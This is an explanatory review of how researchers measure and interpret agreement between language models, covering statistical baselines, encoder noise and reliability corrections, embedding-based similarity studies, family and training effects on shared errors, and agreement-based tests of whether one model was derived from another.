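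Even 56.7% is high for a table of counts. Agreement between two language models on 57% of the tokens in simple text is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they share anything beyond common phrases. The table's percentage will differ for other texts and for larger models, so a researcher has to measure it on the same prefixes as the agreement rate.

More recent work finds the same kind of shared statistics in larger models and other architectures. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

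Michaelov and colleagues also trained three architectures on identical data: a transformer, a modern recurrent network called RWKV, and Mamba, which processes text without the transformer's attention mechanism. After only 80 of the 4,000 training steps, the log probabilities that any two of them gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93. Models at that stage have learned little more than which words are common, so two models can correlate this highly with almost no other ability.

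A researcher can control for this by measuring agreement separately on tokens where an n-gram rule fails to predict either model's choice. Agreement there is harder to attribute to common phrases. Like the baselines for item difficulty, this control may also remove some of what the models really share, because both have learned common phrases.

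## How does the quality of the encoder change the agreement rate?

An agreement rate can depend on two kinds of encoder. One is the encoder inside each model. If its vector lacks something that was in the prefix, the readout can't restore it, so faults in this encoder change what the model answers. The other is a separate embedding model, which researchers often use in studies of free text to judge whether two answers match. It turns each answer into one vector, and researchers treat two answers as similar when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Faults in the embedding model change only how researchers score the answers.

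### One rule, two noisy encoders

In an invented example, every test prefix stops just before a verb, and the correct next token is *is* for a singular subject and *are* for a plural one. Two models apply exactly this rule, but the subject is far back in the sentence, and their encoders correctly register whether it is singular or plural on only fractions $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the prefixes. The two encoders' mistakes are unrelated.

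The models agree when both encoders are right or both are wrong:

$$r_1r_2+(1-r_1)(1-r_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}+2\left(r_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(r_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Agreement is 0.905 if both encoders are right 95% of the time, but only 0.58 if both are right 70% of the time, not far above the 0.50 expected from two coin tosses. Replacing one of the 70% encoders with a perfect one raises agreement only to 0.70, because the other is still wrong 30% of the time.

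In this example each model is exactly as accurate as its encoder, so the formula for agreement also gives the agreement expected by chance. Error consistency, the kappa for right and wrong answers, is therefore 0, even though the models use the same rule. It would also be 0 if the second model used the opposite rule. With encoders that are 70% accurate, the second model's accuracy would then be 0.3, and both actual and chance agreement would be 0.42. Raw agreement does differ between the two cases. It is 0.58 with the same rule and 0.42 with opposite rules, and the difference grows with better encoders. With 95% accurate encoders, the figures are 0.905 and 0.095.

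A high noise ceiling doesn't rule out a poor encoder. A model with fixed weights usually misreads a given prefix the same way each time, so it can agree with itself on every prefix and still misread 30% of them.

### Encoders that lose the same information

A poor encoder can also raise the agreement rate. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and both encoders drop the word *not* when it comes early in a long prefix. One test prefix in ten contains such a *not*, which reverses the right answer. The vectors with and without the *not* are identical, so each model must give the same answer to both versions. If the models have learned to be as accurate as possible, they will choose the answer that fits the more common version. Both then get 90% of the questions right and miss the same 10%. Their error consistency is 1, even if they compute their answers from the vectors in different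 ways.

A model can answer wrongly even when it has encoded the information it needs. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect whether a model's internal vectors contained the evidence for the right answer, such as an object and its colour. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. After allowing for imperfect probes, the figures are at least 77.5% and 61.0%. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) also finds a signal for the right answer in the middle layers of three models on most of their errors, from 68.5% to 91.0% on a benchmark used for all three.

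These results don't rule out the encoder as a cause of agreement, because the readout receives only the last layer's vector, and evidence present halfway through the network may have disappeared by then. They do suggest that two models can fail on the same inputs because their later layers leave the same evidence unused, as well as because their early layers fail to detect it.

### Correcting for unreliable measurement

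Noise lowers a correlation much as it lowers an agreement rate, and statisticians have a standard correction for its effect on correlations. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) derive this correction for comparing two neural networks, or a network and a brain, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*.

Suppose that each system's score on an item is a signal plus noise, and that the noise in one system is unrelated to both signals and to the noise in the other. The noise then leaves the covariance of the two scores unchanged but increases the variance of each. Call the share of a system's variance that comes from its signal its reliability, $R$. The observed correlation is

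$$\rho_{\text{obs}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

If two measurements have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, their observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.648. A true correlation of 0.9 therefore appears as 0.58, and even two identical signals would appear to correlate at only 0.65. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.648 recovers the true one.

The correction can recover the shared rule in the verb example. If *is* scores 1, *are* scores −1, and both are equally common, the answers of two models with 70% encoders correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Suppose each model could encode the same subject a second time with independent errors, perhaps from a paraphrase of the sentence. Its two answers would also correlate at 0.16, which is its reliability. The corrected correlation between the models is then 0.16/0.16 = 1. With the model that has the reversed rule,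 it would be −1.

The correction depends on the encoders' mistakes being unrelated. Rerunning the same encoder on the same prefix would give the same answer and a reliability of 1, so the correction would change nothing. If both encoders miss the same *not*, the correction counts that mistake as shared signal.

### Comparing what two encoders keep for one decision

Qian and colleagues used the correction in a measure they call decision variable correlation. A system's decision variable is the continuous score it uses to choose between two categories, such as cars and chairs. An image that is easy to recognise as a car scores far to one side, and an ambiguous one scores near the middle.

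To calculate the measure, they show both systems the same images and reduce each system's internal vectors to 25 dimensions. They then find the direction that best separates the two categories and record where each image falls along it. They correlate the two systems' positions within each category, so a correlation can't arise merely because both systems tell cars from chairs. To estimate reliability, they split each network's units, or each brain's recorded neurons, in half and check how well the halves agree. Finally, they average the results over all pairs of categories.

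The comparison covered 43 image networks and recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. Pairs of networks were about as similar as the two monkeys, and networks of the same family were more alike than networks of different families. Some of the similarity may come from simple properties of the images, since the raw pixels correlated with the two monkeys at 0.15 and 0.20.

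This similarity between networks is smaller than the one Geirhos and colleagues reported using error consistency, where kappas reached 0.79. Qian and colleagues traced part of the difference to the readout. The networks had learned the fine-grained categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, but the test used broader ones. The original readout combined the probabilities of related fine categories, which made the networks choose some broad categories far too often on pictures reduced to their edges. When they replaced only the readout, with a classifier trained on each encoder's vectors, accuracy rose, the bias shrank, and the kappas between networks fell significantly. On the monkeys' images, kappa averaged 0.23 between networks with readouts trained this way and was 0.22 between the monkeys.

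Qian and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation. When they gave two noisy observers the same preference for certain answers, kappa rose, but the correlation between the observers' decision variables (before the noise correction) did not.

As with question difficulty, the right measure depends on its use. Kappa with the original readout is better for studying joint failures because it includes the models' own biases. Decision variable correlation better shows what the encoders have in common, including information that the models may not use.

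### When one encoder agrees poorly with everyone

A pair of models may score low because one of them would score low with any other model. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) separate the effect of each model from the effect of the pairing with COMPASS, a method for predicting which pretrained models will combine well. In their main application, a small adapter joins a vision encoder to a text encoder so that pictures and their captions get similar vectors.

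COMPASS starts from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each item, it lists the ten nearest other items according to each encoder in a pair, then calculates the proportion of neighbours that the two lists share. This proportion equals the distribution overlap when each neighbour has a probability of one tenth. The average over all items is the pair's "ease". The "ceiling" is the vision encoder's average overlap with a library of ten text encoders, so every pair with the same vision encoder has the same ceiling. The ceiling averaged 0.140 for CLIP encoders, which learn by matching pictures to captions, and 0.058 for encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

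The ceiling is an average, so a pair can exceed it. Gröger and colleagues also prove a strict upper limit. If two training objectives define an item's neighbours differently, and the total variation distance between their ideal neighbour distributions is $\gamma$, then overlap cannot exceed about $1-\gamma$, however long training lasts. But $\gamma$ can't be observed, so the average is used instead.

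The success rate is how often a pair of joined encoders ranked a correct caption first for a picture. Across 72 pairs on one standard test set, it had a correlation of 0.84 with ease, 0.85 with the ceiling and 0.90 with their product. The ceiling contains almost no information about the particular partner, yet it predicted success as well as the pair's own overlap did. Ease still predicted success within a single family of vision encoders, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Some of this correlation could reflect the quality of the text encoders, because the ceiling averages over partners on the vision side only.

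COMPASS predicts whether encoders will combine, not whether two models give the same answers. For agreement rates, it would also be useful to separate what is specific to a pair from how often each model agrees with other models in general. If two models agree on 63% of prefixes, and each agrees with a panel of other models on about 62%, the pair's agreement is barely higher than usual for either model.

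The most direct test of an encoder's effect would degrade or replace one model's encoder, leave everything else unchanged, and record how often that model's answers still match another's. Gröger and colleagues come close to this with CLIP. Further training on image classification lowered the encoder's ceiling at all three model sizes they tried, and caption retrieval fell too. However, they measured neighbours and retrieval rather than how often answers matched. Qian and colleagues measured matching answers, but they swapped the readout and kept the encoder.

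### When an embedding model decides what matches

Two models rarely answer an open-ended question with the same string, so researchers often compare embeddings of the answers. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and measured their similarity with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers drawn at random from the whole pool had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues concluded that different models independently converge on similar ideas. In their best-known example, metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers.

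Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to using random pairs of answers as the baseline. Most such pairs answer unrelated prompts, and their median similarity is about 0.11 because they share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher. A fairer baseline is the similarity of two answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

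They estimated this baseline from the original models' answers in two ways. When they grouped the answers by their embeddings, the median similarity between answers in different groups was 0.72. When a language model labeled each answer's main idea from the text alone, the similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70. Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for most of the difference between 0.11 and the similarities that Jiang and colleagues reported.

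Some convergence remains. When Jiang and colleagues compared repeated answers from the same model, using a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% or 32% of the different-idea pairs, depending on the grouping method. The evidence for convergence between models is weaker, because the average similarities they report range from 0.71, which is no higher than the baseline for different ideas, to 0.82, which is well above it.

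The content of the answers gives better evidence than the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to record what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original answers, which came from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers had one dominant idea, not two, and two picked at random would both mention a river about 81% of the time. But when Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models on twelve topics, the answers about time were among the least varied, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study includes human answers for comparison.

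In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open-weight models 390 prompts in 13 languages. About three people had already answered each prompt. The following similarities all come from text-embedding-3-small, but the prompts and models differ between studies.

| Texts compared | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
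| Different people, same prompt | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Different ideas from models, same prompt | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different models, same prompt | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Different models, same prompt | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| One model's repeated answers | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people, by 0.093, and this held in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long, which could account for part of the gap. Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length only for repeated answers from one model, where it was small.

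They also tested another embedding model, BGE-M3, on the same answers. The similarity between people's answers rose from 0.657 to 0.727. The gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers shrank from 0.200 to 0.143 but remained positive in all 13 languages. It also remained when they counted shared four-character strings instead of using an embedding model. They didn't repeat the comparison between different models, where the gap was 0.093. That gap needs the same check, because changing the embedding model moved the human figure by 0.07. Separate evidence is consistent with their result. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

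Embedding similarity is also an imperfect measure of whether people think two answers match. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers. The ratings of shared meaning correlated at 0.417 with the similarity of whole-answer embeddings, and at 0.606 when the answers were matched sentence by sentence using the same embedding model. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but people gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

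Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on a scale where 1 means two models' answers are as similar as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are only as similar as random answers from the whole pool. The same answers scored 0.905 with whole-answer embeddings, 0.805 with sentence matching and 0.341 with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. The 0.905 has the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues identified, because most random pairs answer different prompts. If different ideas on one prompt also had a similarity of 0.7 in this embedding space, setting the scale's 0 at that level would lower the score to about 0.62.

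The choice of measure affects whether models appear to be growing more alike. Qiu and colleagues found that, across models released from 2024 to 2026, whole-answer embeddings moved closer together, but differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

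## Which models agree most, and does family explain it?

Related models usually agree more often than unrelated ones, but family explains only part of the agreement. On some tests, strong models from different companies agree almost as often as two models from the same company. Accuracy or fine-tuning can matter more than who built the model.

### One model and its relatives

Vera Zúñiga compared Pythia-410m with increasingly distant relatives using the repeated-token test, which gives a model the same token twice and records its next prediction. The comparison leaves out tokens that a model repeats a third time. An earlier version compared which tokens each model repeats, but this mainly measured how many each one repeats. The number of differences between two models correlated at 0.91 with their combined number of repeats.

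All the models in the following table learned from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text.

| Compared with Pythia-410m | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same weights in another number format | 0.713 |
| Its twin, trained on the Pile without duplicates | 0.636 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.390 |
| Mamba-370m | 0.349 |
| RWKV-4-430m | 0.339 |

Agreement falls by 0.08 between the first two rows and by another 0.25 where the rows move from models in the family to models outside it. When Vera Zúñiga replaced the predictions with random tokens of similar frequency, agreement with the twin was only 0.143, so common tokens don't explain the twin's result.

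Rounding Pythia's weights to 8 bits left 90% of its predictions unchanged. Rounding them to 4 bits left 1% unchanged, or 18% with the finer-grained rounding that is common in practice. On these unusual prefixes, a 4-bit copy of Pythia matched the original less often than RWKV did.

The effect of family is hard to separate from the effect of tokenizer because developers normally use one tokenizer throughout a family. Vera Zúñiga extended the comparison to nineteen models with seven tokenizer groups. Sharing a family raised average agreement by 0.203, and sharing a tokenizer raised it by 0.121. These effects overlap, so the 0.203 includes some of the tokenizer's effect.

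Mamba and RWKV belong to different families from Pythia but use its tokenizer. GPT-Neo uses a different tokenizer, yet it agreed with Pythia slightly more often than they did. GPT-Neo and Pythia are both transformers from the same developer, which may matter more than a shared tokenizer, but one small model is weak evidence.

Ten of the twelve models that had a relative in the study agreed most with a model from their own family. When Vera Zúñiga compared only those twelve, both exceptions paired a Mamba model with RWKV. Neither is a transformer, so architecture may also affect agreement.

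### The same recipe with another random seed

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five training runs of Pythia, each with a different seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of text at intervals throughout training.

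For the first 16 training steps, the models have learned almost nothing and all give every token nearly the same probability, so the divergence between them is low even though their top tokens would rarely match. Between steps 16 and 256, they learn how common each token is, and the divergence falls sharply.

The runs then become less alike from step 256 to about step 2,000, as the models begin to use context and each seed leads to a different way of using it. Every model keeps getting better at predicting text during this period, so two models can both improve while becoming less alike. After step 2,000, all but the smallest models slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

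The average also hides differences between words. Runs agree well on function words and frequent tokens, but on rare tokens they end training further apart than they started. Fehlauer and colleagues found the same general pattern when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair.

They prefer KL divergence to correlation because correlation can miss differences in confidence. Two models that predict from word frequencies alone can correlate almost perfectly even if one is much more confident than the other. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlations of 0.93 that Michaelov and colleagues found early in training.

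Token-level KL divergence can't compare models with different tokenizers, so these results don't show whether a change of seed matters more than a change of family. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) does compare the two, but it measures agreement in attention to each token, not in predictions. It finds average agreement of 0.889 between sizes of one family, 0.821 between seeds, and 0.755 between models with different developers and data.

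### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues provide the largest comparison of family with other explanations. They measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. This rate was higher than expected from random choice for all pairs on the larger of their two leaderboards and for 97.5% of pairs on the smaller one. They then used regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to that rate.

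| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from random choice | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Predicted for average models with nothing in common | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Added by the same developer | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added by the same architecture | 0.076 | not available |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate | 0.050 | 0.136 |
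| Variation explained by the regression | 34% | 61% |

Models with "nothing in common" have different developers and, on the larger leaderboard, different architectures. Their agreement rate is already 0.27 higher than random choice predicts, and sharing both a developer and an architecture adds only 0.14. As the earlier calculation showed, tempting wrong options could explain much of the 0.27. On the smaller leaderboard, high accuracy adds about six times as much agreement as a shared developer.

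Similar size also helps. On the larger leaderboard, each standard deviation of difference in size lowers agreement by 0.02.

The effect of architecture is hard to interpret. The larger leaderboard includes many adaptations of other developers' open models, so two models with the same architecture may also share starting weights. The regression also treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations although they come from only 349 models, so its standard errors are probably too small.

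Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama model it apparently came from did so on 97% of the questions both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a person's rating from each model's to estimate its error. For two average models from different companies, the regression predicts a correlation of 0.65 between the errors. Sharing a developer adds only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.65 is probably too high, because both models' errors are measured against the same person's rating, so any oddity in that rating counts as a mistake the models share.

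### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's CAPA with only those models in its group that came from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both collections of hard questions. The trend held in all 14 subjects of one collection and in most tasks of the other.

The trend also appeared with only final answers and with error consistency. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares probability distributions without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

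Stronger models may be more similar to each other because they mainly fail on harder questions. Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that average similarity barely changed, rising slightly for the hardest. However, they averaged over models of all abilities, so this doesn't show whether stronger models are still more similar when the questions are equally hard.

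The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on examples of requests and good answers. A small comparison suggests that this training can affect similarity more than family does. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon models, one a transformer and the other built on Mamba, with transformers from Llama and Mistral. Before instruction tuning, the two Falcons were the most similar pair, with a CAPA of 0.062, and the other pairs scored between 0.011 and 0.042. After tuning, the Falcon pair scored 0.111, but the Falcon transformer scored higher with Llama (0.173) and Mistral (0.158).

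Part of this increase may occur because instruction tuning makes models more confident. CAPA is low when models spread their probability across several answers, even if the models are identical, so it can rise with confidence without any change in which answers they prefer.

All of these models date from before 2025, and developer names say little about how closely two current models resemble each other. Tieman and Markou measure resemblance directly, by how differently two models write. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended requests from 38 models by 20 providers, then compressed the answers with ordinary file-compression software. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of answer $x$ and $C(xy)$ is the compressed size of two answers joined together, their distance is

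$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they shared more phrases, they would compress to fewer bytes together, and the distance would be smaller.

Length and the mix of letters also affect this distance. Tieman and Markou therefore repeat the calculation with the bytes of each answer shuffled, and keep only the part of the original distance that the shuffled version doesn't predict. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity, but it is calculated entirely from the text and doesn't identify what happens inside a model.

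Across ten unrelated benchmarks, this diversity correlated negatively with shared wrong answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of the answers. The correlation was negative on every benchmark, but one of that average size accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Using stronger embedding models to measure meaning shrank the average to −0.128 and −0.106, and using some other compressors also weakened it.

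When Tieman and Markou removed each model's typical level from both measures, the correlation strengthened to −0.257, so the effect doesn't come merely from a few models that are unusual in general. Difference in meaning predicted almost nothing once they controlled for accuracy (correlation −0.019).

Choosing models for diversity had a modest practical benefit. Groups of five models chosen this way gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

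### Choices without a right answer

Accuracy can't explain agreement on requests such as "Name a tree", which have hundreds of correct answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 such requests to 105 models, eight times each. The models answered *oak* 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and *serendipity* 46% of the time when asked just to pick a word.

In an older survey of American students, 31% named *oak* first. Two answers drawn at random would therefore both be *oak* about 90% of the time for the models and 10% for the students. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories.

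Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are given the other models' answers. A score of 1 bit means that about half of the other models' answers match the model's typical answer, and each further bit halves that share. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

Family had a detectable effect on the rarer answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the census, 56 were closest to a relative. Parikh expected about 43 if relatives resembled each other only in how often they chose popular, second-choice or rare answers, not in which rare answers they chose. None of the 5,460 possible pairs stood out after the same correction, but 96 one-word answers give little power to detect such a pair.

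Newer models don't always conform more. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers over successive releases, and so did Claude models until the fifth generation. Claude Fable 5 (1.76), Opus 5 (1.67) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98) then moved away from those answers, but the scores for Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.19 and 1.35. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no clear trend across all the major developers.

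Models in the same family can score very differently. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, the model before any training to answer requests, but V3-0324 scored 1.61 and V3.2 scored 3.23. The later training must account for the difference. Much of the difference comes from how widely V3.2 samples, since the scores were closer, at 1.48 and 2.03, when both models gave their most probable answers.

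Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training shows where the conformity appears. The next table does this for OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a version after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers.

| Stage | Surprise (bits) | Share giving the most common answer |
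|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 54% |
| After preference training | 2.18 | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the change, and it also produced the largest change in two smaller models. Part of this change comes from learning to answer the question. To separate that from a change in preference, Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share for OLMo 3.1 32B, but it moved more probability to the favourite.

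*Serendipity*, by contrast, never appeared in the base model's 199 valid answers, but the fine-tuned version gave it 14% of the time. Later training reduced that to 7% and then 2%.

### Choosing important sentences

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models and people on a longer task. Eighteen models ranked the sentences in 120 web documents by importance, and the researchers kept each model's top fifth. For the human comparison, they used 2,523 sets of passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes.

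In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model chose 14. Two readers shared 4.1 of these, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7. Some overlap comes from a common preference for early sentences or sentences of a certain length. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore subtract the overlap expected from sentences of similar position and length, then divide the remainder by the number chosen.

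| Pair | Agreement beyond position and length |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with itself | 0.272 |
| Three variants of GPT-5.6, median pair | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Models from different developers, median pair | 0.089 |
| Two small models, median pair | 0.041 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

The three GPT-5.6 variants agreed with each other at 78% of the rate at which they agreed with themselves. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which have different developers, the figure was 75%. So a shared developer made little difference among these strong models. Capability or age made a larger difference. Median agreement was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. Nakayashiki and Watanabe can't separate the effects of capability and age, because their newest models are also mostly large and closed.

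The human comparison is less secure than the ranking of model pairs, partly because only the models were given an instruction. The researchers also used each model's strongest choices, but took a random sample from readers who had too many highlights. When they sampled the models' sentences at random too, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still three times the readers' figure.

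### Why do unrelated models agree?

If two models learned the true probability of every next token, they would agree whatever their architecture. This could explain why larger Pythia models reconverge and why accurate models share more errors, provided that the text they learn from contains the same mistakes. It doesn't explain why models agree on "oak", because people wrote most of the training text, and a model that matched people's choices would vary its answers about as much as they do. The OLMo base model gave the most common answer only 23% of the time, although some of that variety comes from failing to answer properly.

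Fine-tuning could produce the extra agreement even if every company used different examples. Suppose two base models both give three trees probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so their sampled agreement is 0.38. If fine-tuning changes those probabilities to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 in both models, sampled agreement rises to 0.82, although the trees are still ranked in the same order and neither model has learned anything from the other. Parikh's results fit this account well for most categories, but not for *serendipity*, which the base model didn't produce at all.

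The favourites that models have in common probably come from shared training data, but shared data isn't enough for high agreement on every kind of prefix. Pythia, GPT-Neo, Mamba and RWKV were all trained on the Pile, yet the other three matched Pythia on fewer than 40% of repeated tokens. Nobody outside the companies can check how much training data the leading commercial models share. Nakayashiki and Watanabe planned to include an OLMo model, whose training data is public, but no provider offered it through an API. In their study, pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country, which doesn't support the idea that national data sources drive the agreement.

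Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can make models from different companies similar even if they began with different data. Tieman and Markou suspect that distillation, similar data and similar training methods all contribute to the narrow range of behaviour they found, but they didn't test this. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, but that doesn't rule out distillation.

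Comparisons of finished models can't separate these causes, because grouping models by developer also groups them by data, architecture, fine-tuning and sources of synthetic text. To separate them, researchers can use controlled training. Training the same recipe with different seeds shows how much agreement that recipe produces, and comparing published training stages shows what fine-tuning adds. Comparing Pythia with its twin comes close to isolating the effect of one change in the data.

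A stronger design would train two base models with the same architecture on separate collections of text, then fine-tune copies of each in two different ways. Among the four resulting models, pairs that share only the text would show the effect of data, and pairs that share only the fine-tuning would show the effect of fine-tuning. Pairs that share neither would show how much agreement remains when models learn about the same world from different sources. Training each model with several seeds would show whether the differences exceed chance.

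Researchers could test the effect of distillation separately by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on the same requests, one with answers written by another company's model (the teacher) and the other with answers written by people. Both copies might agree more with all commercial models afterward because they learned to answer requests. If the first copy's agreement rises further with its teacher in particular, on requests it never saw in training, the teacher's answers caused the additional increase.

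## Can agreement show that one model was made from another?

High agreement can be strong evidence that two models are related, but it can't show by itself that one was made from the other. Two separately trained models can agree more often than a model and its own fine-tuned copy. Tests that use the models' weights or the order of the training data are more direct, but they require information that outsiders often lack.

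A company might fine-tune an open model, claim to have trained its own from scratch, and so avoid the original licence. An organisation that discovers a flaw in one model also needs to know which of its other models may have inherited it.

### Why fine-tuning leaves many predictions unchanged

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and uses far less computation than the original training, so it usually changes most token scores only a little. A small change alters the most probable token only when the top two scores are close.

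In the first section's example, model A gave *mat* a probability of 0.5 and *floor* 0.3, so before softmax the score for *mat* is higher by ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. If fine-tuning raises the score for *floor* by 0.3 relative to *mat*, the model still predicts *mat*. If the probabilities had been 0.51 and 0.49, the difference would have been only 0.04, and the same change would have made the model predict *floor*.

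### Testing a suspected parent

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turns this into a test that needs only the models' answers. The test gives each model incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and records its most probable next token. The prompts exclude openings like "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

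They then compare the suspected child with the suspected parent and with a set of control models. A good control has similar abilities to the suspected parent but is not an ancestor of the child. They conclude that the two models are related only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the child matches the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the best control on 520. The average of the two rates is 0.57, so the test statistic is

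$$z=\frac{0.62-0.52}{\sqrt{2\times0.57\times0.43/1000}}\approx4.5.$$

If the true rates were equal, the parent would come out this far ahead about three times in a million. Nikolić and colleagues require this probability, called the p-value, to be at most 0.05.

The test compares the parent with each control separately, so it uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The example passes easily. The correction is stricter than necessary because a single failed comparison blocks the verdict. Even without the correction, if one control truly matches the child as often as the parent does, the parent has at most a 5% chance of passing that comparison by luck.

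The formula for $z$ treats the two rates as if they came from different prompts, but the parent and the control answered the same ones. A paired test uses only the prompts on which exactly one of them matches the child. Suppose both match on 440 prompts, only the parent on 180 and only the control on 80. The paired statistic is

$$\frac{180-80}{\sqrt{180+80}}\approx6.2.$$

The paired statistic is higher than the unpaired 4.5 because the parent and the control tend to match the child on the same easy prompts. With the same totals of 620 and 520 matches, the paired statistic could be anywhere from 3.4 to 10, so the unpaired statistic can overstate the evidence as well as understate it.

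### How well does the test work?

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of open models. The first had ten pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten fine-tuned descendants of each. The second had 57 smaller pretrained models, 383 descendants and 148 models with no known relatives. The task was to pick out a model's parent, if it had one, from all the pretrained models in the collection.

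In the following table, precision is the share of declared relationships that were correct, and recall is the share of real descendants for which the test found the parent.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

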